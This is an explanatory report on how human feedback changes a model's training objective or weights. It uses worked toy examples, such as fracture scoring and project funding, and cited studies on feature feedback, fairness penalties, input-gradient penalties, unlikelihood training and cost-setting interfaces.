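# Human feedback that changes a model's objective or weights: how well it works and who can give it

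## What human feedback can change in a model

Human feedback, in machine learning, is information from people about how a model should behave, which someone then uses to change the model. Most of it concerns outputs, as when a radiologist marks a fracture on an X-ray or a chatbot user clicks a thumbs-down. People can also change the goal of the model's training or directly alter its weights, the numbers inside the model. This report calls both *model-side feedback*. It is reputed to change a model more than comments on outputs do, and to be harder to give without technical training.

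### How training works

A model is a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. Its parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers in that function. A simple model that predicts whether a public project will get funding might have a dozen parameters, one for each feature of the input, such as the town's population or the cost of the work. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion, according to *Natural Language Processing* by the Stanford computer scientist Diyi Yang (2024). A person can read a dozen parameters and see roughly what each one does, but nobody can do that with 175 billion.

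Training sets the weights, usually from labelled examples. A label is what a person says is the right answer for one example, such as whether a project got its money. The loss function turns the model's error on an example into a number. One common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. This loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

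Gradient descent then lowers the loss bit by bit. The computer works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. It moves all the weights a small step downhill and repeats:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $\alpha$ for the size of the step.

Some tasks have no single right answer to compare a model's output with. For those, practitioners can use a reward function, which is a rule that scores behaviour. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to raise the average score. In an example from Yang's *Learning from Human Preferences*, a faithful summary of a news story about an earthquake gets a reward of 8.0, while a general remark about the Bay Area's weather and hazards gets 1.2.

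Preference training derives its reward function from people's choices between pairs of outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which output people will choose. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's weights to make outputs that the reward model scores highly more likely. A variant called direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

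### Three places where feedback can enter

Supervised training, which is training on labelled examples, fits in one line:

$$\hat{\theta} = \underset{\theta \in \Theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)$$

This formula means finding the weights in $\Theta$ that give the smallest total loss over every input $x$ and label $y$ in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) sorts feedback by the part of the formula it changes.

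A dataset update replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with some $\mathcal{D}'$, by adding, removing, relabelling or reweighting examples. A loss function update replaces $\mathcal{L}$ with $\mathcal{L}'$, often in the form

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \mathcal{R}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty, or regulariser, that grows when the model has some unwanted property. The number $\lambda$ sets how much fit to the data the practitioner will give up to get rid of it. A parameter space update replaces $\Theta$ with $\Theta'$, which changes the settings among which training may search. It can rule some settings out, or add a dimension when the model gains a feature. In the extreme case a person sets the weights by hand, $\Theta'$ shrinks to a single point, and no search remains.

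All of these change the weights, so "changing the weights" is a poor way to tell them apart, and researchers use the terminology loosely. *Designing, Evaluating, and Learning from Human-AI Interactions*, a December 2023 tutorial by Wu, Yang and Santy, classifies reinforcement learning from human feedback under parameter updates. Chen and colleagues leave reinforcement learning out of their scheme. A clearer way to distinguish these kinds of feedback is by where the person's own contribution enters. In preference training, people compare outputs and engineers then build the objective from those comparisons, so it is output-side feedback, however much it changes the model.

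Some definitions of feedback exclude direct changes to the model. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback for text-generating systems by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, defines human feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a judgement, such as a score, a ranking or a comment. A person who adds a penalty to the loss is not giving feedback under this definition. *Bridging the Gap* acknowledges that its definition excludes active learning, where the system picks which examples a person should label, and other human-in-the-loop methods.

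The taxonomy of Chen and colleagues has a second axis, which concerns what the person supplies. Domain-level feedback is a general statement about the task. Observation-level feedback concerns particular data points. In the journal version of the paper, Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates*, give the case of a radiologist who can suggest a pre-processing step for every scan (domain level) or draw a box around the fracture in one of them (observation level). Neither requires any knowledge of the model. Crossing the two axes gives six combinations:

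| | Dataset | Loss function | Parameter space |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain level** | The expert states that everyone under 18 should get a negative label; the practitioner turns this into a rule that labels unlabelled data | The expert names a property, such as fairness between groups or a memory limit; the practitioner writes it as a constraint | The expert edits the weights of a simple model, or chooses among several good models |
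| **Observation level** | The expert labels selected examples, or the practitioner records the expert's ordinary decisions | The expert judges whether two individuals deserve the same treatment; the practitioner fits a fairness penalty to many such judgements | The expert picks features to add or remove |

In the lower middle cell, a person answers simple questions about pairs of individuals and never sees a formula, yet their answers lead to a new term in the loss. A layperson's feedback can therefore change an objective even if the layperson couldn't write one. Most of the scheme assumes that a practitioner translates the feedback into a change to the model.

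### One request, carried out in three ways

Chen and colleagues illustrate the translation with a public official who reviews a model of project funding and wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. This is domain-level feedback, which they say can be applied through the dataset, the loss or the parameters.

It helps to work them through for a simple model, a logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds of funding is a weighted sum of the features:

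$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_{\text{pop}} \cdot \text{population} + w_{\text{cost}} \cdot \text{cost} + \dots$$

The practitioner might change the dataset by adding pairs of invented projects that are identical except for population, with the larger town labelled "funded" and the smaller one "not funded", or by removing past decisions that favoured smaller towns. After retraining, $w_{\text{pop}}$ should go up, but it may still be negative if there are enough old records.

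Through the loss, the practitioner adds a penalty that is zero when the predicted chance rises with population and grows as it falls:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_i \max\left(0,\; -\frac{\partial p(x_i)}{\partial\, \text{population}}\right)$$

With a small $\lambda$, the trained model may still violate the condition, because the penalty for violating it is smaller than the extra error on the data from satisfying it. A large $\lambda$ makes violations rare.

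The practitioner can restrict the parameter space to settings with $w_{\text{pop}} \geq 0$. The odds can then never fall as population rises, even for kinds of project that the records do not contain. Of the routes, this one constrains the model most firmly, and here it takes one inequality. It also transfers worst to large models, because a neural network with billions of weights has no single weight for population and usually no simple inequality that would have the same effect.

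Chen and colleagues note that different updates may yield identical parameters, and that practitioners have pursued the same fairness goals both by sampling data carefully and by constraining the loss. Where this holds, updating the objective cannot produce a model that labels could not also produce, so any advantage must lie in how much effort each method takes.

The official's sentence leaves open how steeply the odds should rise, whether they should keep rising for very large cities, and whether the comparison holds cost fixed. The practitioner has to decide these things whichever route they use, and nobody can tell from a retrained model that a choice was made.

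### The rule of thumb

On 12 April 2023 Yang gave a Stanford lecture on human-in-the-loop natural language processing, in which people correct language systems as they are being built. The slides, *Human in the Loop*, list nine forms of feedback, from labelling more data points to directly changing the objective function or the parameters. Yang describes updating the objective as "more effective" for the model, and labelling as less effective "unless large scale". Yang adds that non-experts may prefer natural-language feedback to labelling, and labelling to model manipulation, while experts may have the reverse order because they know more about which feedback is effective and reliable.

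Yang offers this as a rule of thumb and cites no experiment for it, though the slide deck often cites papers elsewhere. Yang qualifies both preference orders with "maybe", but not the statement about the objective.

Yang comes closest to an argument earlier in the lecture, when comparing global feedback (the domain level) with local feedback (the observation level). Yang says global feedback has larger effects because a labelling function, a short rule that assigns labels automatically, can cover more than 10,000 examples, while a person doing active learning may label only 100. That is plausible, but a labelling function changes the dataset and leaves the objective alone. The example supports favouring general statements over single cases, which is a different comparison from objectives over labels. The two are easy to confuse because a penalty is usually a general statement too.

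The ranking has changed slightly as it has been retold. In *Human-in-the-loop*, notes on the same lecture, Zelikman (2023) attributes the experts' preference to the precision that each form offers, which is not quite the reason on the slides. The December 2023 tutorial by Wu and colleagues keeps the order for non-experts but omits the experts and the remark about the objective, again without a citation. We can't infer much from the omission, since slides get shortened for many reasons, but no evidence for the ranking had appeared in the meantime either.

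"Expert" can also mean different things. For Chen and colleagues, the typical expert is a doctor, lawyer or social worker who knows the subject but not the technology. In Yang's ranking, the people who know which feedback works on a model sound more like engineers. From here on, "non-expert" means someone without machine-learning training, so a senior radiologist counts as one.

Preferring plain-language feedback is different from being unable to give other kinds, and the preference might reflect the tools on offer as much as the people. Chen and colleagues found that earlier research had rarely asked non-technical experts to specify constraints. They suggest this may be because it is harder to show someone a property of a whole model than a single data point, and because the constraint has to be put into a usable, typically mathematical, form. They also point to newer interfaces that let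 non-technical experts edit simple models directly.

### What "effective" can mean

Chen and colleagues ask how a practitioner can make the most "impactful" update from a given piece of feedback, but say it is unclear what "impactful" means. "Effective" is also unclear, since it can mean at least four things. The funding model shows how they differ.

One measure is the amount of change per piece of feedback. A single sentence from the official, turned into a constraint, might alter thousands of predictions, while a single label would alter very few. Chen and colleagues call a measure of this sort naive because some feedback takes more effort to collect. Domain-level feedback may take focus groups and workshops, while labelling platforms gather observation-level feedback quickly. The measure also ignores whether a change is good or bad, so a disastrous edit counts as a large change. Yang warns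 in the same lecture against changes that are large but not thoughtful.

Practitioners usually measure the final model's quality on a held-out test set, which is a set of examples kept out of training and tuning. For a model that sorts cases into classes, they often report accuracy or F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of cases that should have been flagged that were). If past committees favoured small towns, the official's constraint will probably lower the model's accuracy on past decisions, but whether that makes the model worse depends on how good those decisions were.

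Fidelity is the match between the updated model and what the person meant. The official may have cared about need and used population as a stand-in for it. The updated model would then satisfy the constraint perfectly while moving rich suburbs up the list. A test set drawn from old records cannot detect this, so someone has to go back and ask the official.

Finally, an update can make the change the person wanted but also change other answers. Suppose large towns also collect more tax. A constraint that forces $w_{\text{pop}}$ upwards can push the weight on tax revenue down to compensate, which changes the answers for towns that nobody had complained about. A careful reader might spot the shift in a model with a dozen weights. Side effects are harder to spot in knowledge editing, which alters a stated fact inside a language model, because the affected answers could be about anything.

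## Why one change to the model can do the work of many labels

A labelled example adds one term to the sum that training minimises. It gives the right answer for one case but not the reason, which training can find only by comparing many cases. A person can instead supply the reason as a penalty, which affects the weights at every step of gradient descent, whichever examples that step uses. Editing a weight needs no training and changes the output for every input that the weight affects. These are reasons to expect one change to the model to have the effect of many labels, and a model with only two weights is enough to check the argument.

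### Two features that always occur together

Suppose a model scores X-rays for fractures, where 1 means a fracture and 0 means none. Its two features are a visible break line, which is a sound reason to diagnose a fracture, and a tag that the emergency department's scanner prints on its images, which is spurious. The score is $w_1$ if there is a break line, plus $w_2$ if there is a tag. In all 100 training cases, both features are present and the right score is 1.

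A counterexample here is a scan from another machine, with a break line, no tag and a right score of 1. With $m$ labelled counterexamples, training minimises

$$100(w_1+w_2-1)^2 + m(w_1-1)^2 + 10(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

The first term is the squared error on the original cases and the second is the squared error on the counterexamples. The third is a mild, standard penalty that keeps both weights small. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

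$$w_2 = \frac{100}{210+11m}, \qquad w_1 = \frac{100+11m}{210+11m}$$

Without counterexamples, nothing in the data distinguishes the break line from the tag, so training splits the weight equally between them. A practitioner who knows that the tag is an artefact can add a penalty of $990\,w_2^2$ to the loss or set $w_2$ to zero by hand, instead of supplying counterexamples.

| Change | Tag weight $w_2$ | Break-line weight $w_1$ | Score when both are present |
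|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.952 |
| 1 counterexample | 0.452 | 0.502 | 0.955 |
| 10 counterexamples | 0.313 | 0.656 | 0.969 |
| 100 counterexamples | 0.076 | 0.916 | 0.992 |
| Penalty, no counterexamples | 0.009 | 0.901 | 0.910 |
| $w_2$ set to zero by hand | 0 | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| The same, then $w_1$ refitted | 0 | 0.909 | 0.909 |

For a penalty of any strength $\lambda$, the tag weight is $100/(210+11\lambda)$, which is the formula for labels with $\lambda$ in place of $m$. The penalty of 990 therefore reduces the tag weight exactly as much as 990 counterexamples would, and the practitioner could have set it to 99,000 with no more effort. But the labels are also evidence about the break line, so 990 of them would raise $w_1$ to 0.990, while the penalty leaves it at 0.901.

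The hand edit immediately removes the tag's effect, so a scan with a tag and no break line now scores 0 instead of 0.476. But the score on ordinary fractures also falls, from 0.952 to 0.476, because it depended on both $w_1$ and $w_2$, and nobody has adjusted $w_1$ to compensate. Fractures from other scanners, which presumably prompted the complaint, still score 0.476. Refitting $w_1$ corrects both scores.

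The arithmetic is the same if the practitioner is wrong. If someone mistakes the break line for the artefact and puts the penalty on $w_1$, the weights swap values and a fracture from another scanner scores 0.009. Wrongly labelling one such scan "no fracture" would only have lowered $w_1$ from 0.476 to 0.452.

### What perfect knowledge of the features is worth

*InterActive Feature Selection* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2005) measured this effect on 42 problems using real text. Most involved deciding whether a document belonged to a category, such as news about wheat or posts about motorcycles. The features were words and short phrases, more than 33,000 of them in the collection of Reuters news. The model was a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature a weight and places the boundary between categories where the margin is widest. Documents were chosen for labeling by uncertainty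 sampling, which picks the one the model is least certain about.

The advice about features came from an oracle, a program with access to the labels of the whole sample. It ranked features by how much each one reduced uncertainty about the category, and the classifier used only the top $k$. Dropping a feature is equivalent to fixing its weight at zero, so this counts as a parameter space update in Chen and colleagues' scheme. The results make the oracle's advice look better than it was, because the researchers report whichever $k$ scored best on each problem.

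| Average F1 | 7 labels | 7 labels + oracle | 22 labels | 22 labels + oracle | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news (10 problems) | 0.345 | 0.446 | 0.569 | 0.621 | 0.727 |
| Newsgroup posts (20) | 0.072 | 0.222 | 0.210 | 0.290 | 0.446 |
| TDT broadcast and newswire stories (10) | 0.186 | 0.290 | 0.282 | 0.407 | 0.751 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.587 | 0.701 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.963 |
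| Cars or motorcycles | 0.431 | 0.724 | 0.758 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

On the newsgroup and TDT problems, seven labels plus the oracle did slightly better than 22 labels alone, so perfect advice was worth about 15 labels. On Reuters it was worth fewer. That is a useful saving for someone who is setting up a personal news filter, but it is nowhere near the 990 labels of the X-ray example. Even with 22 labels and the oracle, the averages for all three collections stayed well below those for 1,000 labels. (The scores for individual newsgroups, in a longer version by Raghavan and colleagues, average 0.25 with the oracle and 0.06 without it at seven labels. That is a little different from the published averages but has the same pattern.)

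The advantage usually shrank as labels accumulated. On Reuters it fell from 0.101 at seven labels to 0.052 at 22, though on TDT it grew slightly. With 1,000 labels the classifier did better with all the features than with a selection of them. A restriction that helps at the start can therefore worsen a model's performance later unless someone loosens it.

Results for individual categories also vary widely around the averages. For wheat, cutting the vocabulary to 32 features raised F1 from 0.233 to 0.61 with seven labels. For news about interest rates, no smaller set of features beat the full vocabulary with 22 labels. A plausible explanation is that advice about features helps most when a few words nearly define the category.

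Raghavan and colleagues also tried selecting features automatically from the few labelled documents, and gained little or nothing. So the oracle helped by supplying information that those documents lacked, which it got from labels the classifier never saw. A person can replace the oracle only if they already have that knowledge. The eight volunteers the researchers tested on five of the problems had much of it. On average, they found 65% of the oracle's top 20 features, and they took about 3 seconds per feature, compared with 14 per document.

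### Sample complexity

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, analysed a gentler method than dropping features. It keeps them all but divides the penalty on the relevant ones by some number $c$. The main term in their bound on the error for new cases is then proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lVert x_o\rVert^2/c + \lVert x_R\rVert^2}{n}}$$

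Here $x_R$ is the part of an input in the relevant features, $x_o$ is the rest, and $n$ is the number of labels. If the relevant features make up 1% of an input's squared length and $c = 20$, the numerator falls from 100 to about 6, so the same guarantee needs about a seventeenth as many labels. This is only a bound on the error, not a prediction, and it assumes that the person has marked every feature the best classifier uses.

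In simulations on six text collections, Poulis and Dasgupta found that marking a few predictive words helped significantly. Looser marking, which included words that indicated their category as little as half the time, sped up early learning but did some harm once labels were plentiful. *Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback* reports a similar benefit for systems that learn from rewards for their own choices. The reward such a system misses over $T$ rounds grows like $k\sqrt{T}$ instead of $d\sqrt{T}$, where $k$ is the number of relevant features and $d$ is the total number of features.

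Stronger guarantees exist for a kind of correction people make in conversation. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner that classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and names a feature that separates it from a horse, "lives in water". The feature only has to separate the seahorse's group from the horse's, not all fish from all mammals.

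Their algorithm keeps a list of rules, each a set of conditions built around one earlier example. If the horse's rule gave the wrong answer, the algorithm adds "does not live in water" to it, after which that rule cannot misclassify anything in the seahorse's group. If no rule applied and the default answer was wrong, the algorithm starts a new rule. If the inputs fall into $m$ groups, there is at most one rule per group and at most $m$ conditions per rule. Each mistake adds one condition, so the learner makes at most $m^2$ mistakes. With ten groups, the limit is 100 mistakes, whether there are 21 possible features or infinitely many.

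The proof assumes that every group has a single label, that any two groups with different labels differ on a single feature, and that the teacher always names such a feature. Any decision tree with $m$ leaves meets the first two conditions. Almost any other problem also meets them if the groups are small enough, but then $m$ is huge and the bound is weak.

Dasgupta and colleagues illustrated the method on a dataset of 101 animals with seven classes and 21 features. In the run they present, the learner made 14 mistakes before it stopped. A simulated teacher corrected each mistake with a separating feature picked at random. The final rules contained 14 conditions, one from each correction. This supports one reviewer's main concern in NIPS's published reviews of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), that the method seems to shift the whole effort of producing the model to the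 user.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives the most extreme gap between learning from labels and learning from feature feedback. In its example, each input is an infinite string of zeros and ones, and the right label is the digit at one fixed, unknown position. If the learner sees only labels, an adversary who chooses the inputs can force a mistake in every round, indefinitely. With feature feedback, the learner answers 0 until its first mistake. The teacher must then name a feature that explains the label, which reveals the position, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

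The gap is this large only because there are infinitely many possible positions. With a million positions, a learner could predict each label by majority vote among the positions that still fit the earlier labels. Each mistake would rule out at least half of those positions, so the learner could learn from labels alone with at most 19 mistakes. The single correction is also so powerful because it contains the entire answer.

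### What a wrong correction costs

The same theory also bounds how many mistakes the learner makes when some feedback is bad. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) was the first to allow for an imperfect teacher in this setting, but its bound grew with the square of the number of times the teacher violated the protocol. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) reduced the bound to $m(m-1) + mk$ mistakes for $k$ violations. The new algorithm deletes any rule that reaches $m$ conditions, because correct feedback can never make a rule that long. Each violation can still lead to up to $m$ further mistakes, since the learner may have to keep adding conditions to a bad rule until it is long enough to be deleted.

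If a learner would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect teacher, $k$ bad rounds can raise the total to as many as $(k+1)d + k$. With $d = 10$ and five bad rounds, the limit rises from 10 mistakes to 65. Bar Oz and colleagues found that no algorithm can do much better in general, because they constructed problems where every algorithm makes nearly that many mistakes. When people give only labels, a wrong label adds roughly one mistake, plus a term that grows more slowly. These are worst cases, and some problems with feature feedback tolerate errors as well as label learning does. Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which properties of a problem decide this.

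### When the routes are interchangeable

Some changes to the data are equivalent to changes to the loss. For any model trained by minimising the sum of its errors on the examples, listing an example three times in the dataset has the same effect on the loss as listing it once and multiplying its error by three.

In the X-ray example, adding invented scans to the dataset can also have exactly the same effect as the penalty. If an invented scan has a tag, no break line and a correct score of 0, the model's score for it is $w_2$, so its squared error is $w_2^2$. Adding 990 of these scans adds $990\,w_2^2$ to the loss, and training ends at the same weights as with the penalty.

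Poulis and Dasgupta proved a related result for linear support vector machines, in which changing the penalty on each weight is equivalent to rescaling the features. If every value of a feature is ten times as large, a weight one-tenth the size gives the same scores, and its squared penalty is a hundredth as large. Raghavan and colleagues had already used rescaling to apply their volunteers' advice, multiplying the features that people marked as relevant by ten without changing the loss. In their two-feature illustration, a classifier that had relied on both features equally then gave the marked one ten times the weight of the other.

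In cases like these, one change can replace many labels because of what the person making it knows. Both the practitioner who writes the penalty and someone who invents 990 scans with a tag and no fracture already know that the tag is irrelevant. A radiologist who labels scans as they arrive needs only to recognise a fracture, and may never notice the tag. Writing the penalty also requires knowing that the tag is among the model's features and having some idea of how large $\lambda$ should be. Editing the weight safely also requires knowing which other weights depended on it.

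Someone who can label a document correctly may not recognize the words that predict its label. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) give the example of "ct", short for cents, which is highly predictive of Reuters stories about company earnings. A reader who doesn't know the abbreviation may not mark it as relevant, even if they can tell that the story is about earnings. The three researchers prefer to ask for labels and features together, partly because someone who has read a few such stories may work out what "ct" means.

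## Changing the objective through penalties, costs and rewards

To change a model's objective, a practitioner usually starts with someone's request, such as "treat these two groups alike" or "stop repeating yourself". The practitioner then expresses the request as a computable penalty $\mathcal{R}$, chooses its weight $\lambda$, retrains the model on $\mathcal{L} + \lambda\mathcal{R}$ and checks the result.

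Each of these steps can fail. Some wishes have no obvious formula, and Chen and colleagues give societal norms and ethics as examples. A model can also score well on $\mathcal{R}$ without doing what anyone wanted, and the final check may miss this if it shares a flaw with the objective.

### A fairness penalty

Demographic parity means that a model makes favourable decisions at the same rate in different groups. Suppose a lending model's approval rates are $a = 50\%$ for group A and $b = 30\%$ for group B. Chen and colleagues use a penalty from earlier work, which is 1 minus the average probability of approval in the protected group. If that is group B, the penalty is $1 - b$. Unlike the more obvious squared gap, $(a-b)^2$, it does not depend on group A's approval rate.

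A toy calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the ordinary loss is $(a-0.5)^2 + (b-0.3)^2$, so that it is lowest at the original approval rates and rises as the model moves away from them. Minimising the new loss gives these rates:

| $\lambda$ | Squared gap: group A | Squared gap: group B | $1-b$: group A | $1-b$: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 45.6% | 34.4% | 50% | 50% |
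| 1 | 43.3% | 36.7% | 50% | 80% |
| 1.4 | 42.6% | 37.4% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 40.5% | 39.5% | 50% | 100% |

The squared-gap penalty closes half the distance by turning down people in group A who would otherwise have got loans. The other penalty doesn't affect approvals in group A, but it produces parity at only one value of $\lambda$. Above that value it favours group B, until the model approves everyone in that group. Reaching parity this way also increases ordinary loss by 0.04, twice the limit of 0.02 for the squared gap. Someone who asked for "demographic parity" could get either outcome.

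Neither formula specifies which members of group B should get the extra loans, so both penalties would fall just as far if the model picked the recipients at random. The ordinary loss discourages random picks because a loan to someone who can't repay counts as an error, but a large $\lambda$ gives such errors less weight relative to the penalty.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

A penalty can also apply to the features that a model relies on. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used input gradients, which measure how much a model's output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. A person marks the parts that ought to be irrelevant, and training then penalises large gradients there:

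$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2$$

Here, $x_{nd}$ is feature $d$ of example $n$, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ for that example. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person has marked that feature as irrelevant for that example and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square added in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right and only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy recovered to 96%, the same as the network's accuracy on normal digits.

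They also combined measurements of tumours with measurements of iris flowers, so that a network could predict the class from either. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the flower measurements were missing from the test cases. When training penalised the network for relying on those measurements, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

A synthetic task shows roughly how many labels a penalty can replace. Its images were five pixels by five, and a network could classify them by either of two rules, one about the four corners and one about three pixels in the top row. With a penalty on every pixel outside the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples. Without the penalty it needed almost 10,000. This saving is much bigger than in the experiments of Raghavan and colleagues, where perfect advice about words was equivalent to about 15 labels, but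 in this task four pixels contain the whole answer. Penalizing the corners instead, which pushed the network towards the other rule, made accuracy lower than with no penalty until there were enough examples. Both rules were correct, so true advice about what to ignore can still slow learning.

Practitioners normally choose $\lambda$ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on a validation set, which is data held back from training. This doesn't work if the validation images have the same grey squares, because a model that uses the squares will score well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the error on the labels are about equal. In their tests, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference. If $\lambda_1$ is far too large, the network does no better than guessing, because a model that gives every image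 the same answer has input gradients of zero and therefore no penalty.

The penalty also covers only small changes to the input, so a network could have a near-zero gradient at a marked pixel and still respond to a large change there. And someone has to mark the right features, which Ross and colleagues acknowledge is difficult when single inputs, such as pixels, mean little to the person. Marking was easy in their tests because they had planted the misleading features themselves.

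Another version of the method needs no marks. It trains a model, penalises the features that model relied on most, and trains another. An expert could then choose the model that relies on the most sensible features. On the digits, one round restored normal accuracy, although in some cases later models went back to using the squares. Choosing among trained models requires much less technical knowledge than writing a penalty, but no outside experts took part in these experiments.

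*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) presents CAIPI, a system that shows a user an example, the model's prediction and an explanation of that prediction, such as the words that most influenced it. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes an irrelevant word, the user marks that word. CAIPI then makes several copies of the example with the word changed and the label kept, and retrains the model on them. The user's feedback on the explanation therefore changes the dataset but not the loss function.

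Teso and Kersting say that a penalty on gradients might work better in practice than the copies they used. They chose copies because copies work with any kind of model, while the penalty needs a model whose gradients can be computed. They also suggest hiding the explanations in the early rounds, because a model that has barely started learning may give arbitrarily bad explanations and confuse the user.

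### Penalising repetition

The examples so far involve small classifiers, but Yang's lecture illustrates updates to the loss with unlikelihood training, a method for reducing repetition in language models. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019), one model continued a sentence about the languages in a song by writing "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row.

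The ordinary loss for a language model depends on the probability it gives to the next word of a human text. It doesn't take into account what happens when the model writes at length. Unlikelihood training adds a term for words the model should avoid:

$$\mathcal{L}'_t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_t}\log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $x_t$ is the correct next word, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the set of words to discourage, and $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$. With $\alpha = 1$, an unwanted word with a probability of 0.9 adds about 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 0.11.

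Someone still has to define $\mathcal{C}_t$. In the simpler version, it contains every earlier word in the passage except the correct next one. This is a crude stand-in for bad repetition, because 49% of words in the human text that Welleck and colleagues used had already appeared among the previous 128. The other version has the model write a 100-word continuation and penalises only words in phrases it has already used.

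The table shows results for a model trained on Wikipedia articles. Greedy search always takes the most probable next word, while beam search compares several possible continuations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human text, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeated four-word phrases, greedy search | Repeated four-word phrases, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
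| Penalty on earlier words | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Penalty on repeated phrases | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The penalty on earlier words made the model slightly worse at predicting text, but the more precise penalty on repeated phrases did not. A better $\mathcal{R}$ can therefore reduce how much performance the model loses by satisfying it. The phrase penalty also took only 1,500 updates to apply, on a model that had already had up to 150,000.

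This is good evidence that changing the objective can achieve what more data of the same kind does not. GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on a large collection of text, had the same problem, and the phrase penalty cut its repetition from 50.6% to 4.2%. But Welleck and colleagues didn't compare the penalty with human feedback, such as ratings that mark repetitive text as bad, so we can't tell from the experiment how many ratings would have the same effect.

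Crowdworkers preferred text from the model with both penalties to text from the ordinary model 82% of the time. This fell to 59% or 60% when the ordinary model used a better way of picking its words, such as sampling at random from the likely ones or blocking phrases it had already used, and neither of those preferences was statistically significant. Language researchers preferred the penalised model more clearly, choosing its text 83% and 74% of the time in the same two comparisons.

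The penalty's strength also has to be retuned for each use. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) describes this strength, $\alpha$, as varying between tasks and datasets.

### Letting people set the cost of errors

Some parts of an objective are easier to explain to people without technical training. Anyone who uses email knows that losing a real message in the junk folder is worse than seeing an advertisement in the inbox. A classifier can use this if somebody puts a number on each kind of mistake. If $p_i$ is the probability that a case belongs to class $i$, and $\text{Cost}_{ij}$ is the cost of calling it $j$ when it is really $i$, the expected cost of answering $j$ is

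$$\text{Risk}_j = \sum_i p_i \cdot \text{Cost}_{ij}$$

The classifier gives the answer with the lowest risk. Suppose a message is junk with probability 0.8, losing a real message has a cost of 10, and leaving junk in the inbox has a cost of 1. Filing the message as junk has a risk of $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, and leaving it in the inbox has a risk of $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$, so the classifier leaves it there. The costs change the decision without any retraining, so the model's weights and probabilities stay the same.

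This becomes laborious with more classes. Six classes need a table of 36 costs, and the costs interact. It is also hard to put a number on a user's annoyance. *Interactive Optimization for Steering Machine Classification* (Kapoor, Lee and colleagues, 2010) describes ManiMatrix, a system that lets people request changes to the results instead. It displays a confusion matrix, a grid that counts how many cases of each true class the model put into each predicted class. If too many cloudy days are classified as rainy, the user clicks a down arrow in the cell that counts them. The system searches for costs that lower the count by one while changing the rest of the grid as little as possible, then shows the new grid. Users can also lock a cell, which biases the search towards raising or lowering its count. If the search finds no suitable costs, the system reports that the request is not feasible.

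Sixteen people compared ManiMatrix with an interface where they typed in the costs. They worked on problems with three and six classes. In some tasks they tried to match a target grid, and in others they tried to raise or lower certain cells as far as they could. They averaged 104 seconds per task with ManiMatrix and 142 when typing in costs. Their grids also improved more with ManiMatrix, by 14.4% of the cases compared with 9.7%. Moving to six classes slowed people down significantly only when they typed in the costs.

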